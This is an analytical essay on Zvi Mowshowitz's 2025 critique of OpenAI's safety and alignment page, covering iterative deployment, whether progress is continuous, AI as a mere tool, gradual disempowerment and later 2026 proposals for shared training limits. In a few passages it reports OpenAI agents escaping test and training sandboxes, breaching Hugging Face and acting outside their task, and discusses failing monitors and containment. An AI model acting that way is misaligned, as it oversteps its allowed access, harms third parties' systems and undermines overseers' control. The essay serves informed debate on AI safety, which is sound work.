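# Zvi Mowshowitz's critique of OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"

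## What OpenAI published and how Mowshowitz answered

In March 2025, OpenAI published *How we think about safety and alignment*, a page on its website explaining how it tries to build increasingly capable AI without causing serious harm. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz responded almost immediately with an essay, *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), in which he praises most of the page but strongly disagrees with its underlying assumptions.

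Mowshowitz writes Don't Worry About the Vase, a Substack newsletter that follows AI developments, and cross-posts it to LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in the dangers of advanced AI. The newsletter publishes a long weekly news roundup and separate essays on single documents. The roundup for that week, *AI #106: Not so Fast*, lists the reply to OpenAI under "Also this week", next to a post about GPT-4.5, which was then a new OpenAI model.

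OpenAI's page is undated. TechCrunch, in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead criticizes the company for 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (2025), reported that the page had appeared "earlier this week" and that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had objected to part of it on Wednesday. That puts publication in the week of Monday 3 March 2025. Mowshowitz replied within days, on Wednesday 5 March, according to a collection of LessWrong posts on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI has since reworded parts of the page, and Mowshowitz quotes the earlier version.

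TechCrunch describes alignment as the process of designing AI systems that behave in desirable and explainable ways. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is harder to define, but it roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI defines it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Obsolete's *End of an Era*. In Fortune, Nolan (2025) used a stricter test in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, under which an AGI must match or beat a person at all cognitive tasks. Mowshowitz thinks the term is notoriously hard to pin down and sees no clean line between AGI and other systems. OpenAI's page is compatible with that view, since the company treats the first AGI as one system in a long series.

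### The OpenAI page

OpenAI presents the page as a snapshot of its current thinking and admits that some of it may be wrong. OpenAI defines safety as enabling AI's good effects by mitigating its bad ones.

OpenAI's argument starts from a change in how it expects AGI to arrive. It used to picture a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. It now expects continuous progress, in which each system is somewhat more useful than the last and the first AGI is one more step. If AGI comes in a jump, in OpenAI's view, a developer can only practice for it by treating today's weak systems with far more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI says it did this with GPT-2, a language model it at first held back in 2019 for fear of misuse, although Brundage, who took part in that decision, disputes the account. If progress is continuous, OpenAI argues, the current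 system is a good guide to the next one, and developers learn most by putting it to use.

OpenAI therefore favors iterative deployment, which means releasing successive AI systems and using what it learns from each to make the next one safer. It expects this to improve its understanding of safety and misuse, and to give society time to adapt while people enjoy the benefits. If progress toward AGI is continuous, the company writes, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". Its main example is chain-of-thought models, which were new in early 2025 and work through a problem in written steps before answering. OpenAI wants to learn how to make these models safe by watching how people use them. It also says that specialists disagreed about the release of ChatGPT because those who expected a sudden jump to AGI saw the release as a setback for AGI safety, while those who expected continuous progress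 saw it as a chance to learn.

Although OpenAI describes progress as continuous, it predicts that the world after AGI will probably differ from today's more than today's differs from the world of the 1500s, and that the transformation will begin within a few years. Judging "from today's AI systems", it then sorts what could go wrong into three kinds of failure.

Human misuse covers people who apply AI in ways that violate laws and democratic values. OpenAI's examples include censorship, surveillance, personalised propaganda, phishing, scams and malicious actors who can do harm on a new scale. Misaligned AI covers systems whose behaviour departs from the relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. Such a system might have unintended consequences when acting for its user, influence people to do things they otherwise would not, or undermine human control. OpenAI notes that the damage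 grows with the system's power. Societal disruption covers the harms of rapid change, such as inequality, social tension and shifts in a society's dominant values. OpenAI also includes in this category the danger that authoritarian states will harness AGI better than democracies do.

Within each kind, OpenAI describes harms ranging from those to a single person, through painful setbacks for humanity, to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". For hard choices between developing capabilities and limiting risk, it relies on its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how the company tests models before release and what requirements they must meet. In the April 2025 revision, a month after the page appeared, OpenAI set a high threshold for severe harm: the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

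The rest of the page sets out five principles. The first is embracing uncertainty, by which OpenAI means treating safety as an empirical science. The company does not believe it can predict every alignment problem from theory, so it moves in small steps and measures as it goes. It warns against assuming "alignment by default", the hope that present training methods will keep producing well-behaved systems, and it treats lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones. OpenAI also accepts that a future model's risks might outweigh its benefits. In that case it would look for ways to reduce the risks, probably while testing the model in secure settings. It might restrict the model to trusted users, or release technologies the AI had developed without releasing the AI itself.

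Defense in depth means stacking several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. OpenAI borrows the idea from aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles. During training, it teaches models core safety values, how to handle conflicting instructions from different sources, and how to withstand inputs designed to trick them. Its other layers include information security, monitoring after release, intelligence from public sources, and external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave.

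OpenAI's principle of methods that scale concerns systems more intelligent than people. Safety techniques for these systems must improve as models become more capable, since a technique that depends on a person spotting errors will fail once the person cannot follow the work. OpenAI cites its research on AI-written critiques that help people notice flaws, its use of GPT-4 in content moderation, and its use of the reasoning model o1 to improve that model's own alignment. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* sums up this last method, deliberative alignment, as constitutional AI (training against written principles) plus chain of thought. OpenAI believes that more intelligent models can help align superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability), but concedes that this is "not yet proven".

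Under the principle of human control, OpenAI wants society to set broad bounds on what AI may do, and wants people to be able to express their intent and supervise systems that outperform them. It relies partly on written rules, above all its published Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and on which it invites public comment. Because rules cannot capture every value, OpenAI also tries to teach models context, common sense and the spirit of an instruction. It writes that people must be able to intervene and deactivate capabilities even when AI runs on personal devices or in networks of interacting agents, and might be able to replicate or adapt its own objectives. It proposes remote monitoring, secure containment and fail-safes for this purpose.

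The remaining principle, community effort, is based on the view that no single organisation can make AGI safe. OpenAI says it contributes published research, shared tests, funding for outside work, cooperation with government institutes in the United States and Britain, policy proposals, and voluntary commitments ahead of legislation. It ends the page by asking for feedback, especially from people who may disagree with its position.

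### The reply

Mowshowitz had already written a detailed critique of the second version of OpenAI's Model Spec, and his biggest criticisms were of its long-term implications. He welcomed the new page as further openness from OpenAI.

The essay is organised around three core assumptions that Mowshowitz attributes to OpenAI and rejects:

- AI will remain a "mere tool", his term for AI that only does what people direct it to do and never acts as an independent party. He calls this the biggest crux.
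- AI will not disrupt "economic normal", meaning a world where property, savings, basic rights and access to the means of survival still work roughly as now.
- AI progress will not involve phase changes, which are steps between models at which existing precautions stop working or no longer fit the threat.

Mowshowitz calls the assumptions about tools and the economy implicit, and the one about phase changes explicit. He later adds another implicit assumption, not in the opening list, that releasing a model matters only through its direct effects. He thinks this leaves out how a release affects investment, competition and the habits of other developers.

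Mowshowitz next objects to OpenAI's three kinds of failure. He considers this his most important disagreement on the details, and he traces it largely to the mere-tool and economic-normal assumptions. He would at least highlight a fourth danger, gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control step by step because each decision they hand to AI brings a local advantage. He agrees with OpenAI that many solutions will require complex coordination and shared responsibility, and says humanity has a chance only if it can do this. He then spends several paragraphs attacking people who regard such collective steering as tyranny, a dispute in which OpenAI is closer to his side than to theirs. Last, he goes through the five principles one at a time, mostly approving of them but doubting how well they will work once systems are much more capable.

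Mowshowitz explains that his essay concentrates on what he disputes, but that "mostly I think this document was very good". He supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions. He is in "violent agreement" about the need for methods that scale, and he writes "please do all of it" about the measures listed under human control, apart from worries about the emphasis on democracy. He also calls on the other major labs to publish similar documents. He considers the document strong "given those assumptions", so a reader who rejects the assumptions may admire its candour more than its strategy.

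Other critics were similarly divided, and some were much harsher. Brundage praised most of the page but disputed its history of GPT-2. The psychologist Gary Marcus told Nolan that it felt like "marketing". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligence, published *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which welcomed the page and its invitation to critics but urged companies to stop racing to build superintelligence. Mowshowitz objects in his essay that the plan depends on things he does not expect to stay true, but he does not call on OpenAI to stop racing.

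That complaint holds only if OpenAI actually makes the assumptions Mowshowitz calls implicit. Neither "mere tool" nor "economic normal" appears in OpenAI's text. Mowshowitz infers both from OpenAI's proposals, its choice of examples and the dangers it leaves out. An omission is fairly weak evidence, because a company may leave things it believes out of a short public statement. OpenAI might also hold an assumption as an aim rather than a forecast, and Mowshowitz's wording varies on this. In his opening list, the assumption is that AI "will" remain a mere tool, while in his fuller summary OpenAI thinks AI can remain one if developers make that a design goal. Showing that the forecast is wrong would not by itself show that the aim is a mistake, although an aim nobody can achieve is also a poor plan. To support the attribution, Mowshowitz needs passages in which OpenAI's reasoning fails without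 the assumption, and any passage in which OpenAI plans for the opposite counts against him.

OpenAI explicitly states the claim about continuous progress near the top of the page and bases its case for iterative deployment on it, so the dispute there is over how strong the claim is and whether it is true.

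## Whether progress is continuous and release makes AI safer

OpenAI justifies releasing its models by arguing that progress toward AGI is continuous, with each system only somewhat more useful than the last. It concludes that lessons from the current system carry over to the next, and that releasing the current system and watching what people do with it therefore makes the next one safer. Mowshowitz doubts the premise and both conclusions. Usefulness might rise smoothly while the methods that keep a system safe stop working at some point. Even if the lessons do carry over, a release has effects beyond what it teaches the developer.

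### What "continuous" means

OpenAI never defines the word. It describes a series of systems "of increasing usefulness" and counts the steady growth in usefulness over the years as an advantage for safety.

MIRI's response, which gives one writer's views rather than the institute's, explains that forecasters usually call progress continuous when a new result falls on the trend that past results would suggest. The writer finds this meaning odd next to OpenAI's prediction that AGI will change the world more than the last five centuries did, starting within a few years. The writer thinks the prediction is reasonable but depends on new processes such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building better AI systems. Even if such an upheaval could be predicted, that would not make it safe.

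"Continuous" might also mean slow. The MIRI writer suspects that OpenAI means this, objects that centuries of change in a few years is the opposite of slow, and calls the combination "doublespeak". This is a little harsh, because many small steps in quick succession add up to a large change, so OpenAI can expect both small steps and a transformed world without contradicting itself. But it then needs enough time between steps to learn from each one.

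Iterative deployment requires that no step from one model to the next takes the developer past the point where its safeguards fail. A steady trend does not guarantee this. Suppose some dangerous ability doubles every three and a half months, without any jumps, and so grows about elevenfold in a year. If a safeguard fails at ten times today's level, it will fail in a little under twelve months, and three and a half months before that, the ability will be at only half the level that defeats it. A developer that releases one model a year takes elevenfold steps. If it releases a model at every doubling, the steps are much smaller, but it has only three and a half months to study each model before the next one arrives.

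Real models show a similar gap between a smoothly improving score and the abilities that come with it. In November 2026, OpenAI published its models' perplexity scores, which measure how well a model predicts text (lower is better). *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Over that fairly narrow range, the models went from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and then to results on open problems in mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. If so, a developer could forecast its next model's score accurately and still not know which safeguards the model would need.

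The scores may not follow a steady trend either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a huge leap to GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits it had little text to test the models on.

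### Past jumps and future ones

In his original essay, Mowshowitz concedes that he does not expect an instant transition from AI that can do little to AI that improves itself, and that AI will probably become far more useful before progress runs away. But he claims that important phase changes can still occur between one model and the next.

OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1, and Deep Research, an AI agent that searches the web and writes reports, each felt to him like a plausible case of discontinuous progress that opened up new kinds of use. These examples are weak evidence for his conclusion because he offers impressions instead of measurements and does not show that any of these models defeated the safeguards OpenAI had at the time. OpenAI could cite the same examples as evidence that iterative deployment can work despite large steps in progress.

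Mowshowitz puts more weight on the future. He expects that as models become more capable, some safety methods will stop working and failures will become more dangerous. Both are likely to happen together because they have the same cause. He also points to "o-ring" arguments, which hold that AI is of limited use as long as a process still needs a person. If AI does nine steps of a ten-step job, the person doing the tenth limits how fast the job gets done. A small improvement in the AI may be enough to automate that last step and remove the need for a person.

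Mowshowitz fears that developers will "inevitably respond too late" if they treat past success as a guarantee and refuse to act on an exponential trend until its effects are visible. OpenAI partly addresses this concern on its page, where it writes that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it wants to work on safeguards even for risks that are far from deployment. Where it cannot observe a dangerous behaviour in the real world, it plans to look for it by testing models with restricted capabilities in secure environments. Mowshowitz quotes part of this passage as excellent.

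OpenAI also calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive", conceding that some may not carry over to later ones. The argument therefore supports releasing models for as long as the lessons hold, but it includes no way to recognise when they no longer do.

By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist was using language closer to Mowshowitz's. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that the next few years will probably bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" than the last three. He describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company and become harder to interpret as systems improve. He still thinks that, over several years, AI gets steadily more intelligent as developers train it on larger computers. But a steady trend over several years is little help to a developer trying to learn from one model before releasing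 the next.

### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI cites GPT-2 as its example of how a developer behaves when it expects AGI to arrive in one jump. Nolan reports that when OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, it withheld the full version and the source code and gave a few news outlets limited access to a demonstration. Many academic researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. One AI publication wrote an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model. OpenAI later released a partial version, and the full model months after that.

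Mowshowitz thinks this history supports caution. He says critics wanted OpenAI to publish the full model at once for anyone to download, when nobody understood what the effects might be. The effect turned out to be "nothing", but OpenAI could not have known that in advance, and he thinks the whole point of iterative deployment is to find out while you can still turn the model off. He overstates OpenAI's control, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, but OpenAI could still have withheld the full version if the partial one had caused trouble. Mowshowitz adds that people who remember that OpenAI "looked silly" without understanding exactly why the decision was a mistake will learn the wrong lesson.

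Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, interprets the episode similarly. He says the launch was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, since OpenAI released the model incrementally and shared what it learned at each step. He says "none of" OpenAI's caution depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous. Brundage is only one participant, but he was closely involved. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

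Brundage is also worried about the future, because he thinks the passage sets up a burden of proof under which a company keeps releasing models unless someone produces overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI's page as a whole does not support such a rule, since OpenAI commits there to acting before risks fully materialise. His complaint applies better to the GPT-2 passage, where the only example of a company holding back a model illustrates a view OpenAI has given up.

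OpenAI has changed that passage. In the version Mowshowitz quotes, expecting a jump leads developers to treat today's systems with "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power". The present version says that "safety lessons come from" treating them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI also changed its statement that it "didn't release" GPT-2 to say that it "initially didn't release" it. Nolan's article of 7 March 2025 quotes the new wording about caution, so OpenAI made that change within about two days of Mowshowitz's essay.

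The new wording describes caution more fairly, as a source of lessons, and the word "initially" corrects the record. But OpenAI still says it handled GPT-2 as it did because it expected a sudden jump, and Brundage denies that this was the reason.

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raises a more practical doubt. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often, with minor changes each time, and that some of OpenAI's systems could differ greatly from its earlier releases. He was not convinced that one system would have much the same impact as the next. This objection does not depend on any theory about AGI, because users see a large jump when a company releases a year of progress at once, even if progress inside the company was smooth.

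Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to humanity, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful capabilities before developers have fully mitigated them. OpenAI's plan reduces this danger by including tests before release as well as after. But OpenAI's need to learn from deployment implies that tests before release can't find every problem.

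### What else a release does

OpenAI traces the disagreement over ChatGPT's release to different expectations about progress, but Mowshowitz thinks this misses the release's main effects. In his view, it set off a massive increase in the use of language models and in spending on them. It also brought OpenAI far more capital and attention, and helped turn OpenAI into a product company. He writes that people can argue about whether these effects were good, but that the effects have little to do with whether progress is continuous.

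Releases have other effects beyond the model's own users. Competitors can copy a released model's abilities by reverse engineering or by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Releases also change beliefs about who is ahead. Mowshowitz finds it bizarre how much the exact timing of r1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mattered. If leading companies routinely release models as soon as they are ready, others will follow.

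OpenAI's page includes one such indirect benefit, since it expects gradual releases to give society time to adapt. The effects Mowshowitz lists could cancel some of that benefit. A release gives people early experience with a new ability, but if it also attracts investment and competitors, the next system arrives sooner and people have less time to adapt to the current one.

Mowshowitz fairly criticizes OpenAI's written argument for assuming that only direct effects matter, but OpenAI has not ignored indirect effects in practice. Pachocki writes that when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, it hid the model's written reasoning from users partly to prevent distillation.

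Mowshowitz also suspects that OpenAI deploys iteratively mainly because it is good business. He thinks safety currently favors the same choice, but he considers this "essentially a coincidence". If he is right, OpenAI's record of releasing models is weak evidence of what it would do if safety and profit conflicted. A case in which caution hurt its business would be a better test.

### When to stop

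Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment on the condition that developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop". He argues that it would be strange for a developer to embrace uncertainty by releasing a model when it is very unsure whether the release is safe, especially if the release cannot be undone or the model might escape the developer's control. Releasing a model can both reduce uncertainty and add to it, and the developer has to judge which effect is larger.

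MIRI's writer would stop much sooner. The writer argues that scientists have no duty to run an experiment that is likely to kill everyone, and thinks existing evidence already points to danger, since more intelligent minds have had a powerful advantage over less intelligent ones for the last 50,000 years. The writer takes OpenAI to imply that only building frontier models yields meaningful evidence about alignment. OpenAI's wording is milder, since it wants to learn from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles", which leaves some room for theory.

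The responses OpenAI lists for a model whose risks outweigh its benefits all apply only after the company has built the model. The page names no finding that would make OpenAI stop building more capable models.

Mowshowitz thinks that whether release makes AI safer depends partly on how a company releases its models. A developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run or modify it (open deployment), or keep the model on its own servers (closed deployment). Mowshowitz argues that closed deployment can be "far more aggressive while staying responsible", because the developer has much better options if something goes wrong. This is compatible with OpenAI's warning that anyone considering publishing weights should think about how a malicious user could retrain the model.

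Events in 2026 support only part of this claim. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached the data-sharing site Hugging Face. Pachocki writes that the agents respected one boundary by not trying to manipulate people, but took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of their training. In September, another OpenAI agent escaped from a training sandbox, which is meant to isolate a model from outside systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models.

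A company that keeps its model on its own servers can pause it, as OpenAI did, but nobody can pause a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Pausing a model does not, however, undo a breach of somebody else's systems. The incidents also began in testing and training, before any question of release arose. Both the OpenAI page and Mowshowitz's reply concentrate on what happens when a model reaches the public, but some of the danger from agents that can break out of containment comes earlier.

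The pause also bears on Mowshowitz's suspicion about motives. OpenAI says it came "at a real competitive cost", which would mean the company put safety ahead of business in this case. But this is OpenAI's own account, and the company kept selling existing models while it paused the development of new ones.

Pachocki's September essay goes further than the 2025 page. He writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers have shared safety bars, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He also promises OpenAI will hold back scaling unilaterally if necessary. He is concerned partly because OpenAI's main method of monitoring its models is becoming less reliable.

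He still defends part of the original argument. He thinks the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI systems. He also points out that alignment progress has usually come from general AI progress, which supports OpenAI's view that developers learn safety by building. He says OpenAI directs its research toward recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. On the day he called for a slowdown, OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, as Constantin (2026) notes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*.

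Mowshowitz (2026), in an essay also titled *An Alien Mind*, calls Pachocki's essay an excellent warning and says he would have much more confidence in OpenAI if more of its communications were like it. He observes that OpenAI is not trying to steer away from recursive self-improvement. He would prefer AI that was worse at improving itself and better at mathematics or medical research, and he blames competition for pushing developers in the opposite direction.

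In November, OpenAI proposed something closer to a stopping rule. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the company's scores and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone".

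Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather give up on superintelligence altogether than lose human control over the future by building it. Constantin reports that their limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman want the rules to be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

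These proposals bring OpenAI closer to Mowshowitz on the most important point for iterative deployment, because such a limit is useful only if safeguards that work below it might fail above it, even if progress is smooth. The limit would also restrict what developers build, whereas the 2025 page mostly discussed what they release.

Perplexity may be a poor place to set the limit. It measures only pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns to predict text. Mowshowitz points out that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages, so a cap at GPT-4's score would have done little to hold back o1 or Deep Research, two of the jumps he listed in 2025. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that the capabilities of openly published models still rise about half as fast at a fixed perplexity as they do at the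 frontier of such models. If the result holds for closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support a limit but think that developers could game this one and that other ways of pacing AI would work better.

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In it, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released the company's own pretraining curve, offered to work on shared measures, and wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Kaplan calls the measure an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it, which a full system for pacing AI would have to make up for. The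 measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code.

OpenAI now accepts that developers need a stopping point, but Altman and Brockman have not said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

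## Whether AI can remain a tool in a recognisable economy

Shared limits on training would restrict how capable AI becomes, but not how much authority people give to the AI they already have. OpenAI wants people to stay in charge even of systems that outperform them. Mowshowitz thinks that competition will make this almost impossible, and that people could lose control even if no AI disobeys them.

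### What counts as a mere tool

For Mowshowitz, AI is a mere tool only if it follows directions, people stay "in the loop" on the decisions that matter, and anyone picturing a future society can ignore AIs as independent or competing economic agents. The last condition is the hardest to meet. An AI that negotiates contracts for its owner is following directions, but if millions of such AIs decide who trades with whom, a description of the economy that leaves them out will be wrong.

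Mowshowitz uses the word "tool" more loosely than earlier writers did, since he allows that a company might build agents and still try to keep them as mere tools. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as his model of a tool. It works out a route and displays it, but leaves the traveller to follow or ignore it, so an AI that books the trip would not be a tool by that standard.

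### How people would give up control

Mowshowitz concedes that AI could in theory remain a mere tool, but only if people sacrificed much of its usefulness, and he expects them to refuse. He predicts that people will give AIs goals, turn them into agents, and remove the human "once the human is not contributing to the loop". At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI suggested that it would design its agents to keep people involved. Mowshowitz expects rivals to put pressure on that design and users to do everything they can to undo it. He also expects some people to hand over authority by accident, for fun, or because they think AI should be free.

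Suppose a wholesaler uses AI to negotiate purchases, and an experienced buyer approves every contract at a cost of $40 in staff time. At first the buyer catches a bad contract one time in 50 and saves $5,000 each time, so approval is worth an average of $100 per contract and the firm keeps it. Then the AI improves until the buyer catches a bad contract only one time in 500. Approval is now worth $10 and still costs $40. A rival drops it, saves $30 per contract and answers suppliers in minutes instead of hours. At 20,000 contracts a year, human approval costs the wholesaler a net $600,000, and the wholesaler also loses deals because it responds more slowly.

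The AI in this example does exactly what the firm wants. But once the buyers have left, nobody at the firm can judge the contracts. Bringing people back would cost far more than $40 a time, especially if the suppliers' AIs write contracts too long for anyone to read. The $10 is also only what approval is worth to the firm. It leaves out the chance that a human buyer would have hesitated before ruining a supplier that employs half a town.

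The "o-ring" argument about the last human step comes from the economist Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, a product's value depends on the quality of all the steps multiplied together. If nine steps each go right 99% of the time and the tenth only half the time, the process succeeds about 46% of the time. Raising the tenth step to 99% adds about 45 percentage points. If the other nine steps each worked only 80% of the time, the same improvement would add less than 7 points. The benefit of fixing the weakest step grows as the others improve, so if that step is a person, the pressure to remove them is greatest when AI does all the other steps well.

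By the same arithmetic, while a person still does the last step better than any AI, improvements in the other steps make that person more valuable. OpenAI's own researchers seem to be at this stage. In September 2026, the company said that more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention (Fortune, 2026). People still set its research priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. But several teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems, because agents now handled much of that work.

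Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from firms to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people influence large institutions partly through explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions cannot function without them. A government that needs its citizens as taxpayers and soldiers has reasons to look after them, whatever the constitution requires. If AI supplies the revenue and the army, those reasons weaken. Losses in one area lead to losses in others, since whoever holds economic power can use it to shape politics and culture. They conclude that people could permanently lose their influence without any AI seizing power. The paper describes how this could happen but does not measure how far the process has gone.

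Aligned AI might warn people that this was happening, but the wholesaler in the example above would still have the same rival after being warned.

Regulation can override competitive pressure. Regulators require every airline to put two pilots in the cockpit of a large passenger jet, although the autopilot does most of the flying, so no airline can undercut the others by dropping one. Mowshowitz's prediction is about what happens without such rules, and he leaves room for them when he says that keeping AI a tool would take actions "no one involved is going to like".

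### A temporary stage

Readers of Mowshowitz's essay disagreed about whether AI might stay a tool for long enough to be useful. A sceptic compared keeping AI a tool to not building advanced AI at all, arguing that both are technically possible but fail for the same nontechnical reasons. The sceptic found it especially hard to believe that people could keep AI a tool but could not pause it. Another reader replied that tool AI might only be needed until developers had used it to solve the safety problems of other kinds of AI, so a few leading companies would have to cooperate for a while, rather than everyone forever. The sceptic answered that a pause could be temporary too, and that violations would be easier to notice. The other reader agreed, but thought a pause would have to last longer.

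The temporary plan is easier than the permanent one, but it still requires restraint from the companies that would gain the most from moving beyond tools.

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would keep AI a tool by not building AGI. In *Keep The Future Human*, he proposes combining AI components, none of them close to AGI, with ordinary software to make powerful systems that people can monitor and understand. He thinks many companies building AI tools implicitly assume that nobody will build AGI. OpenAI cannot share that assumption because it is trying to build AGI.

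### Whether OpenAI makes the assumption

OpenAI does consider AI that would not behave like a tool. In the current version of its page, it plans for systems that adapt their own objectives. If Mowshowitz means that OpenAI expects AI always to do only what people direct, this passage is evidence against his claim.

But OpenAI responds by keeping the power to deactivate such systems. It treats them as a danger to contain, and nowhere describes a society in which they are a lasting presence. This fits the other version of Mowshowitz's charge, that OpenAI thinks AI can remain a tool if developers make that a design goal. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* takes its title from a vision that Altman and Pachocki set out in 2026, in which they also committed OpenAI to delivering tools for people to use. That vision describes what OpenAI wants, but Mowshowitz objects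 that wanting AI to remain a tool will not be enough to keep it one.

The power to deactivate AI also addresses only part of the worry. The wholesaler can switch off its purchasing AI, but then it has nobody to do the buying. OpenAI writes that people must be able to intervene "meaningfully", which in a case like this would require a workable alternative to the AI. OpenAI does not explain how society would keep one.

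### Economic normal

Mowshowitz calls his definition of economic normal "rather forgiving". It requires that savings, basic rights and access to necessities survive, that growth not be fast enough to make everyone's economic intuitions useless, and that wealth still give its owner real protection from events.

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI assumes AI will remain a tool in a recognisable economy, despite predicting a bigger change than the one since the 1500s. In his view the economy of the 1500s was fully normal, so a change of that size could still leave the basic rules of economic life in place. This understates how disruptive the sixteenth century was. In Mexico and Peru, invaders brought better weapons and unfamiliar diseases, and within a few decades many people had lost their property, freedom or lives. If anything, that history supports his worry about what happens to people who can no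 longer compete.

OpenAI does not say what will survive the change, so the comparison does not commit it to economic normal. The assumption is easier to see in the harms OpenAI lists, which include inequality and authoritarian governments pulling ahead because "access to AGI will determine economic success". Both are problems in a world where people still own things and compete with one another.

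Mowshowitz defines economic normal and says it is not "remotely" safe to assume, but he gives no separate argument for why it would end. Much of his case seems to depend on AI ceasing to be a tool. If AIs became economic agents, they could outbid people for land and energy. A retired person's savings might then buy cheap manufactured goods but not a home. If a few owners no longer needed anyone else's work, economic normal could also fail while AI remained a perfectly obedient tool.

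*The future will be weirder than that*, an essay addressed to animal advocates, argues that AI progress will either slow down or make the world radically strange, with no plausible middle ground, because AGI would replace human labour and judgment in every field, whereas earlier technologies only sped up growth. This difference is a good reason to distrust comparisons with past centuries, but it does not rule out a long period in which AI transforms some fields while law and habit keep it out of others.

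Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think such a period is the likely outcome. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products. They say adoption is slow because organisations must change how they work, and slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign them around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. They also think companies that deploy AI they cannot control will suffer for it, and would expect the same for a wholesaler that dropped human approval too early.

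This is a good reply to the claim that competition always rewards giving AI more authority. It is less helpful once the AI makes fewer mistakes than its supervisor, because sensible firms then give it more authority too, just as careless ones do.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that they count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and that the word does not mean trivial or predictable. Two months later, they published a joint article in Asterisk magazine with some of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. The two sides agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with Mowshowitz is therefore about how soon such systems will arrive.

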